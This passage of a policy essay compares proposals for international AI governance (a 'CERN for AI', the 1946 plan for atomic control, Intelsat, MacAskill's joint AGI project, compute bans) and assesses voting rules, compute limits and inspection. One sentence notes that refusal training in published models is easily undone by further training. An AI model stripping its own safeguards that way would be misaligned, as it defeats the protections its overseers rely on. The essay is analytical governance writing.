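Even sympathetic university leaders asked for much more money. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual survey of AI, said after three sessions on RAISE that he still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". That is a little harsh, because grants for AI in biology or climate science have an obvious use. The fair complaint is about the name "CERN for AI", since RAISE would spend about a third of one per cent of what Juijn and colleagues proposed and would not build a shared machine.

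Before RAISE launched, the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* urged the Commission to make it an independent body with a central research hub, which would use the public share of computing time at the gigafactories. The Commission instead chose the distributed form that its scientific advisers had recommended. It plans to expand RAISE from 2028, alongside a "moonshot" on kinds of AI beyond large language models.

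France, Germany and five other states are founding a shared laboratory that comes closer to the proposals because it will hire its own researchers. But it may get only 100 million chip-hours of public computing a year. The machine that Juijn and colleagues want would supply about 1.75 billion, even counting each two-processor unit as one chip.

### How far AI resembles particle physics

The comparison with CERN holds best for money and equipment. No university and few small states can afford a frontier training run, just as no European university in 1954 could build an accelerator on the scale CERN planned. Many teams can share one large computer. Governments can also commit to a line of research for longer than investors, who may lose interest if it earns nothing for ten years.

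The comparison with CERN holds less well for what the laboratory would produce. CERN's members share their discoveries easily because findings such as the Higgs boson can't be sold. The main exception is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented there in 1989. CERN gave the technology away in 1993, and American companies made most of the money from it. That was very successful science policy, but a government that wants a CERN for AI in order to catch up with those companies would hardly consider it a success. To keep the commercial benefit at home, the laboratory would need patents, licences and restrictions on access, and its members would argue over how to divide the benefits.

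Secrecy causes a similar problem. CERN can publish everything because its results aren't dangerous. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep advanced cybersecurity research and some model weights in a secure zone, so their proposed laboratory could not adopt CERN's rule that members publish what they find. It also could not easily adopt CERN's ban on military work, because a model that finds flaws in software can also help to attack it.

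CERN also has little competition for its staff. A physicist who wants to study the highest-energy collisions has to go there, and those who leave for a bank or a software company do not build a rival collider. A CERN for AI would hire from the companies it hoped to catch up with, and those companies could hire its best people back.

The laboratory's computing hardware would wear out quickly. The LHC should run for more than thirty years, but Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts four years on average. Replacing €18 billion of chips and network equipment every four years would cost €4.5 billion a year, about three times CERN's whole annual budget. Governments would therefore have to commit to buying the hardware again in almost every parliamentary term.

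These differences are most serious for a laboratory aimed at industrial independence or at building AGI jointly. They matter less for a scientific computing service, because its users can publish and don't need the newest chips. Safety research falls in between, since much of it can be public but the most useful parts may require access to private models.

### Whether it would fall behind

Researchers have already pooled their efforts to build a large model. In 2021 and 2022, the company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, mostly volunteers. They trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, in under four months on a French public supercomputer and published it in July 2022. Its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, including many that companies had neglected.

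Training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, slightly more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier and about a sixth of what Google used for PaLM in spring 2022. In a Stanford comparison later that year, BLOOM did worse than the original GPT-3 on English tasks. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the public a much more useful system.

BLOOM shows that people from hundreds of institutions can agree on the data, design and release of a large model and finish it, but not that they can stay near the frontier. Its computing time, worth a few million euros, was too little for that, and BigScience ended after about a year, leaving no permanent team to build the next model. A laboratory with €10 billion a year would have neither problem. But the Swiss team behind Apertus did have permanent institutions and public machines, and its model was also about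 two years behind the frontier.

Chatham House expects a public laboratory to lag for another reason. It would depend on companies to explain their newest systems, and companies want to keep their data and designs to themselves. Even if companies published their safety findings, others could act on them only after a delay. Good researchers might then prefer to work where the best models are.

Juijn and colleagues reply that a laboratory pursuing different ideas does not have to keep up with every release, and that if the plan failed, it could still rent its machines to companies and universities. This is a good answer for basic research, where a model two years old is often good enough to test an idea, but it is weaker for their economic argument. They want Europe to have competitive models of its own, and they acknowledge that inferior models may find hardly any users in a winner-takes-most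 market. An unusual method that worked would have to be scaled up in competition with companies that could copy it as soon as the laboratory published it. The resale value of the machines is also doubtful, because chips lose value quickly and a glut is most likely in the same slump that would leave the laboratory short of money.

They are more convincing about size. The EU's usual compromise is to give every country a share, and they cite a project in which 16 states planned to train models in their own languages with less than €100 million between them. Their own plan would allow at most five computing sites, because chips exchange data constantly during a training run and long distances slow them down. Irgens and Hoos go further and propose a single centre. The main argument for one site is that people learn more from colleagues in the same building. The machines could be several hundred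 kilometres away, as they already are for many company researchers.

### A laboratory or an inspectorate

People who mainly fear a catastrophe from AI often object that a CERN for AI would be a distraction. They think the urgent problem is that nobody can make companies obey a safety rule, which another research centre would not change. A new laboratory that trained its own models might even add a competitor to the race. Merging the leading companies into one international project could end the race, but it is the version those companies and their governments are least likely to accept. These critics would prefer that governments agree on limits and then create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check compliance.

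A laboratory could not enforce anything. But inspectors need to know what to look for, and nobody yet has reliable tests for many of the dangers they would be policing. Chatham House regards a CERN for AI as a possible addition to regulation and other international bodies, but warns that expecting too much of technical research could distract governments from regulation.

A CERN for AI and an inspectorate would compete for ministers' time and for staff, but not much for money, because an inspectorate would cost far less than €30 billion. Few engineers can tell what a frontier model is capable of, and most of them already work for the companies that an inspectorate would inspect.

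## Why did the 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy fail?

Inspectors need to know as much about the work as the people they inspect. In March 1946, five American advisers concluded that an international body could gain that knowledge only by doing the dangerous work itself. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed that such a body control the world's uranium and own every plant able to make material for bombs. People usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the State Department committee that appointed the advisers, and David Lilienthal, who led them and headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer had run the wartime bomb laboratory, and the other three advisers were business executives.

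### Why the advisers rejected inspection

They first tried to design an inspection system, in which countries would keep their own mines and reactors, promise not to build bombs, and admit inspectors. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that such a system would give no security.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report identified rivalry between countries as the main obstacle to controlling atomic energy. As long as countries ran dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others of cheating and be tempted to cheat too. Inspectors would struggle to settle these suspicions because lawful and unlawful work look alike. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it for weapons, so an inspector has to judge what the owner intends. Suppose one of 50 national plants is secretly diverting material. If inspectors detect cheating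 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect an honest plant 10 per cent of the time, they will raise more than five false alarms for every real one. Other governments would therefore be slow to act on any alarm.

If an international authority owned all such plants, countries could no longer lawfully compete in this work. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine or built a dangerous kind of reactor would be breaking the law, whatever the purpose. An unauthorized mine would therefore be enough of a warning, without proof of what the ore was for.

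Barnard and colleagues thought the human problems of inspection were even more serious than the technical ones, and doubted that an inspectorate could find the staff it needed. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Barnard's group thought good engineers would not want a career looking for bad faith, and that those who took the job would fall behind in their field and be unable to search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. They expected an authority that did its own research and ran its own reactors to attract better people and know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat.

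The authority would leave safe work to countries and companies. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. Medical tracers, small research reactors and some power stations counted as safe. The power stations would burn "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with something that stopped it from exploding. The advisers calculated that the authority's own reactors would produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from these stations, so the authority would have owned roughly half of the world's nuclear power.

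No guard force could stop a country from seizing the authority's plants on its own soil. The advisers therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized its share, others would have similar facilities within their borders.

The plan looked feasible because no chain reaction could start without uranium, rich ore lay in relatively few places, and the metal had little commercial use. The advisers admitted that control would be far harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

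Denaturing was the weakest technical part of the plan. The State Department published the report on 28 March, and by 9 April General Leslie Groves had called Manhattan Project scientists together to reconsider denaturing because so many questions had arisen, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the plan's lessons for AI and other technologies, say that denaturing does not work, though people then believed it did. They are right about plutonium. Mixing uranium-235 with ordinary uranium does stop it from exploding, but a country with an enrichment plant can separate the two again.

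### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to conservatives in Congress, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. In his speech of 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority and its control of dangerous plants but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. He argued that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the authority's plants, which left no time for debate.

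Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. His speech is vaguer. It proposes to bring the world's uranium under the authority's "dominion" and to decide the form of control separately for each type of deposit.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay.

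The two governments disagreed most seriously about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs only once international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners while the United States was still adding to its stockpile. If the ban had come first, the United States would have given up its main counterweight to the Soviet army with no reliable way to check what the Soviet Union did next.

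At the end of December 1946, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the Soviet abstention amounted to a veto. By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of adoption, according to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs that year and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

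### Bad design, bad faith or incompatible interests

Some critics blamed Baruch's changes. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained in July 1946 that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal how much uranium it had and how far its research had got before the United States gave up anything. Wallace argued that American ignorance of these two things was the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantage. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's agreement. But Baruch had stressed the veto issue so much in public that he could hardly compromise on it.

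But the original plan would probably have met the same Soviet objection. Barnard and colleagues left the timetable to negotiation, and the letter that Acheson's committee attached to their report said the United States need not stop making bombs when the authority began work. A more tactful negotiator could have offered a fairer timetable, though the plan did not include one.

Neither the American nor the Soviet government negotiated in good faith for long. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope and continued the talks for propaganda, while the Soviet Union wanted both propaganda and any technical information it could extract. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself fully to building a bomb. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed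 the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A recollection that late is weak evidence, but the Soviet bomb programme continued throughout the talks, which is much stronger evidence.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better drafting and more honest diplomats. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants, which American bombers could then target. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb to defend Europe. American allies also dominated the United Nations, so a Soviet physicist advising the delegation expected the United States to control the proposed international authority in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe can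 imagine success only in a very different history, for example if the two countries had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating.

This explanation seems the best of the three because it also accounts for much of the bad faith. A government that expects to lose from an agreement has little reason to negotiate sincerely. The explanation also covers more than reluctance to give up sovereignty, which *Cold War to Code War*, an article by the campaign group ControlAI, blames for the failure. Both governments were reluctant, but they also faced different risks at each stage, and even a country willing to share sovereignty would have worried about going first.

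### What came instead

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. Governments later adopted parts of the 1946 plan separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants but owns none of them, although Barnard and colleagues had thought inspection inadequate by itself. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks it with visits, seals, cameras and samples.

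Some of the problems foreseen in 1946 are real. Japan's unfinished plant at Rokkasho would separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. In Iraq before 1991, inspectors regularly visited the declared sites and found nothing wrong while the government secretly enriched uranium with magnets, a method most experts considered obsolete. The agency has since gained wider rights of access, but only in countries that accept them.

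Enforcement failed in North Korea. Samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but it refused further access, and Chinese opposition helped keep the Security Council from imposing sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Baruch's worry about the veto therefore had some basis when the violator was a small country with a powerful ally.

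Inspection has also had successes. South Africa dismantled six bombs, and inspectors were able to check its account of them in 1993. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s, though American alliances and pressure are a large part of the reason.

Urenco is closer to the joint ownership that Barnard and colleagues wanted. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together using centrifuges. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy firms share the rest. Urenco sells reactor fuel commercially, while a committee of the three governments supervises exports and access to the technology. It has no monopoly, but it has lasted more than fifty years. It let West Germany enrich uranium in plants that its neighbours partly owned and could monitor.

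Shared ownership protected the enrichment plants better than it protected their designs. In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Centrifuge plants were also easier to hide, because they need about a fiftieth of the electricity of the wartime gas-diffusion method. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the great size of enrichment plants was "not a law of nature".

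### Does AI have an equivalent of uranium?

The 1946 plan depended on finding activities that an authority could separate from harmless work, that outsiders could see, and that few people could carry out. An international monopoly on dangerous AI would depend on finding an activity that meets the same conditions.

| Activity | Can an authority separate it from harmless work? | Would outsiders notice it? | Is it scarce? |
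|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining in 1946 | Mostly, since uranium had few other uses | Usually | Rich ore was |
| Uranium enrichment | Not from making reactor fuel, so the authority would own both | Yes for diffusion plants, less so for centrifuges | Yes, but less so after Khan |
| Large training runs | Only by choosing a compute limit | They would see the data centre but not the computation | Yes, while runs need so many chips |
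| Making advanced chips | Partly, since the same factories make other processors | Yes | Extremely |
| Holding frontier model weights | No, since companies need them to serve customers | No | Only until someone copies them |

Large training runs are the obvious candidate for international ownership. An authority could own every run above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP and leave smaller ones to companies and universities. But a data centre that trains a model can also serve customers, so finding one that the authority doesn't own would not prove a violation. To get the clear warning that the 1946 plan promised, the authority would have to own every very large data centre, including those that serve customers. Governments already controlled nuclear technology in 1946, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, but this authority would have to take over a large part of a private industry.

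More efficient algorithms would also force the authority to keep lowering its compute limit and taking over more ordinary research. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is less than the Swiss universities used to train Apertus. Bomb designers also learned to use less material, but they still needed kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

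Weights fit the plan even less well. A careful audit may reveal a theft of plutonium because the owner has less of it, but someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, as Khan did with the centrifuge designs. The nearest equivalent to denaturing is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers have repeatedly undone such training in published models with a little further training. A thief still needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run thousands of copies at once.

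That need for chips makes the comparison with uranium more useful again. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips. A new factory for such chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so it would be at least as hard to hide as a uranium mine. An authority that owned the factories could decide who received AI chips and still sell chips for phones and computers freely.

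An international body that controlled the chip factories would not immediately control the chips already in private data centres. But chips that escaped its control early on would matter less over time, because AI chips last only a few years, whereas half of any stolen plutonium would remain after 24,000 years. Better algorithms would counteract this by letting people do more with the chips they had.

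The concentration of chip-making also recreates the political problem of 1946. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, as the United States once controlled the bomb, and China is building its own industry so that it doesn't depend on them. China would have little reason to stop building until it had a secure share of the chips, which the United States would have little reason to grant until inspectors were working in China.

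## What would a frontier AI project owned by several governments look like?

Governments that trust each other could start a joint project without China and let it join later. The philosopher William MacAskill outlines such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which is unusually concrete and includes a draft treaty. The United States would have most of the votes, eight allies could restrain it on a few major decisions, and other countries, including China, could buy shares later. He modelled the plan on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network.

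### How Intelsat worked

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned a satellite system, mostly for calls between the United States and Europe. The Kennedy administration wanted a system that also reached poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and it wanted a quick success in space. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Telephone carriers and the public each held half of its shares, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors.

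MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested according to how much they expected to use the satellites, and their votes were proportional to their investment. The United States started with about 60 per cent, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent, however many countries joined. COMSAT managed the system and hired manufacturers by competitive tender.

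Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes besides the American ones, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days about the budget, contracts, launches or satellites, the extra share required fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

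Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, was founded in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. They also added an assembly in which each country had one vote, though a board with weighted votes kept control of daily business. Intelsat had almost no competition for more than a decade, but regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

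Both sides benefited from the delay between the two agreements. The Europeans accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and were willing to lose influence after making them.

Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share a valuable technology it could have built alone, but weaker evidence that governments can create a monopoly in AI. In 1964 no company had a working global network to give up, and only the US government could launch a Western satellite of this kind. It used that power in 1974, when it launched France and Germany's Symphonie satellite only after they agreed not to use it commercially. This helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. Today companies own nearly all the AI chips, and the United States depends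 on Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers to make them. MacAskill and Hadshar think this dependence gives allies more reason to expect a good deal than they had in 1964, but could also slow negotiations.

### MacAskill's design

The nine founders would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, but Taiwan could buy shares later under the name Chinese Taipei.

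The organisation would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop them. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than any that would otherwise take place. MacAskill admits this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts it because a developer with a long lead could stop for several months at a dangerous point. The project would be certain to speed up development, but it would pause only if politicians chose to use the lead that way.

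He thinks most of the benefit depends on the project having a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a while, and on the leading country being unable to use the project to become a dictatorship. If rivals could still train frontier models, the project would be just one more competitor. Members would therefore forbid training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the organisation approved them, and would let it check that the resulting models could not do much to automate AI research. That check would be difficult to apply, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing software, which is one of the main things customers pay AI companies for.

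The limit is probably now below the frontier. The figures that Berg and Ho used for Grok 3, released in early 2025, imply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate of fourfold a year, the largest runs would have reached about 1.6 × 10²⁷ in early 2026 and would pass 6 × 10²⁷ in early 2027. This is an extrapolation, because companies seldom publish the real numbers. The limit would still cover the largest runs, but the organisation would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, which MacAskill's draft would allow.

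Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres if the United States tried to seize the project after AGI had been built. MacAskill does not settle whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, a single frightened or bribed government could stop the whole project. If several had to agree, the United States might be able to obstruct the others. He suspects that the United States would reject the switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

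The founders would also divide the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders (two-thirds) agreed. MacAskill suggests using a mathematical technique called secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, and six determine a more complicated curve, a polynomial of degree five. The key to the weights could be the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, with each founder holding one other point on the curve. Any six founders could then combine their points to work out the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

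This protects the weights much better in storage than in use, because chips cannot, in practice, run a large model while its weights are encrypted. Once the founders had unlocked a model for an American data centre, a readable copy would be on American soil, and the other eight founders could not make the United States give it back.

### Who could outvote whom

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that had not attacked members or trained models above the limit without permission. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, but companies would have none.

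The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision by itself. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights, amending the treaty, and setting limits on the document that tells the AI how to behave. If every share carried a vote and everyone outside the founding group objected, the founders' 67 per cent would just be enough. They would fall short if they lost any member holding more than a third of a percentage point.

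That calculation assumes that all the shares belong to someone who can vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of all shares, would then have 67.5 per cent of the votes and could pass major decisions alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale, unless the rules counted unsold shares in the total. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing that have not joined would vote with their 10 per cent, since influence over decisions appears only in the list of benefits for members.

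| Shares that carry a vote | United States | All nine founders | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No; it needs 14.7 more points |
| All except the 23 points on sale, because they are unsold or companies hold them | 67.5% | 87% | Yes |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | No; it needs 8 more points |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

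MacAskill's summary adds a second requirement that would prevent this. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to a major decision, so the United States would need five allies, and any four founders could block the decision. The draft treaty omits this requirement, which matters far more to the smaller founders than their shares do, because 15 per cent cannot block anything if the other shareholders side with the United States.

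The list of major decisions also leaves out approving a training run outside the project and changing the 10²⁷ limit. As the draft stands, the United States could use its ordinary majority to exempt its own companies from the ban. Adding both decisions would be a simple change to the text, but it would take away some of the control that is meant to make the plan attractive to the United States.

The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was in 1964. Members would agree on permanent rules within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But Intelsat's members renegotiated when Europe was getting stronger and could start building satellites. The United States would have little reason to accept a 40 per cent cap if AGI gave it a much larger advantage than it had at the start.

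### One facility and a worldwide ban

MacAskill wants to build AGI faster than others and use the lead to be careful. An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), instead called for advanced AI to be developed only in a single secure laboratory, whose member states would ban such work everywhere else in the world.

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. It would increase their capabilities slowly and stop if it could not show that the next step was safe. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Researchers would work in separate compartments on machines with no outside connection, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting the laboratory in a neutral country such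 as Singapore.

They recommend a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit, which would have made even the Swiss universities' Apertus illegal. In 2023 it would have affected a handful of developers, but today it would cover every successor to GPT-4 that people use at work.

All countries could join the consortium and share its benefits, and most would take part in the ban without access to the dangerous research. The proposal has no voting rules, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough to enlarge. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries might start with national bans and then combine them in a treaty. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies had substitutes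 to sell, however, whereas nobody yet knows how to make an equally capable AI that is provably safe.

Governments could agree to a ban without building a shared laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that countries prohibit the largest training runs and that those in a middle range require approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the consortium proposal, now campaigns for a prohibition too, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act before another warning shot. A ban alone avoids disputes over who controls the laboratory, but people who want the benefits of AGI soon would have less reason to support it.

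### Finding hidden training runs

Both monopolies would fail if a country could secretly train a model above the limit. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) separate three jobs: checking what known chips are used for, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even with a low limit, because inspectors can switch off a site they don't trust and very few factories can make or package advanced chips. Hidden chips are the weak point, because a low limit can be exceeded at a smaller site, which looks more like any other building.

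Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 per cent of its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 does roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A site with 10,000 of them would therefore need four years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and about 35 hours to reach the consortium's 10²⁴. A cheat could shorten the four years by linking a dozen or more small sites, but each extra site would increase the chance of discovery. Satellites could therefore do much to enforce the higher limit, while enforcing the lower one would depend on sales records, informers and intelligence agencies.

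Those records have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch had matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific buildings, though it searched for large sites and used public sources. Governments could find many more by requiring owners to declare their chips when the treaty took effect.

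Hausenloy and colleagues planned to rely first on cloud companies to refuse training jobs above the limit. This was sensible when most developers rented their machines. It would not stop Google, or xAI at its Colossus site, because these developers own the data centres they use.

### Why the United States would accept limits

MacAskill thinks the United States would gain from sharing the cost, attracting foreign researchers and securing its supply of chips. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders would pay at least $150 billion of that for their 15 per cent, about five times the EU contribution proposed in the CERN for AI plan. But the United States would still have to pay most of the total, and its companies have been raising very large sums without giving any foreign government a vote.

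Allies could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, a group of countries could close their markets to American AI, or several allies could build a competitor together, as European governments did with Airbus. MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely now, but he expects governments to behave very differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it could leave them powerless. Allies would bargain best if they formed a group before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

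Events in 2026 gave allies more reason to want such a group, but it remained unclear whether they could get what they asked for. In June, the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a domestic security worry, and foreign customers lost access. In *The Moonshot*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) argued that officials had not seriously considered the effect on allies. He thinks a country that takes frontier AI seriously and cannot rely on the United States would want its own frontier system, but that such countries have failed for years to get close to building one.

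The present US administration would be hard to persuade. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). MacAskill could answer that an organisation with an American majority is not global regulation, but American companies would still have to stop their largest training runs or ask permission for them, and the US government has not imposed any such requirement even on its own.

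The US government has been more willing to cooperate on science. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, a declaration about using AI to speed up research and giving scientists more access to advanced computing (IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026)). At least five of MacAskill's nine founders signed (the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand). The declaration contains no plan for joint frontier training, and no government is publicly known to have proposed a jointly owned monopoly since.

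### If China stays out

China could join MacAskill's project as an ordinary shareholder. One strong reason to join would be that members could buy the frontier chips that American export controls now deny China. In return, it would have to stop its own largest training runs and accept supervision by an organisation in which the United States held a majority, terms similar to those the Soviet Union rejected in 1946.

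If China refused to join, the members' ban would leave the second most advanced AI industry free to continue. Members would cut China off from chips and all AI-related trade, which would slow it down but also push it to develop its own chip industry faster. Members would be relying on their lead to stay ahead, and if China feared permanent subordination, it might try to steal the model weights or attack data centres. MacAskill hopes to reduce that fear by offering countries in good standing a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. But a government that doubted the promise would have no way to enforce it once the project had built superintelligence.

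At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

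Even the incident channel needs more work before it can operate. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

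The governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, as its foreign ministry repeated after the September summit (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). MacAskill avoids the UN because he expects a project there to make more concessions to authoritarian governments and to get stuck in the Security Council. The dialogue could still help either plan a little. After exchanging incident reports for several years, officials would have some practice in checking each other's claims, and any ban that included both countries would need those checks.

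### Objections to shared ownership

Forethought argues that a committee of nine governments need not be too slow, because allies would have influence over only a few decisions and the United States would manage the project from day to day. That would help once the project was running, but getting it started could still be slow. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law to the interim agreements, which was quick for a treaty. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would become 16 times larger in that time.

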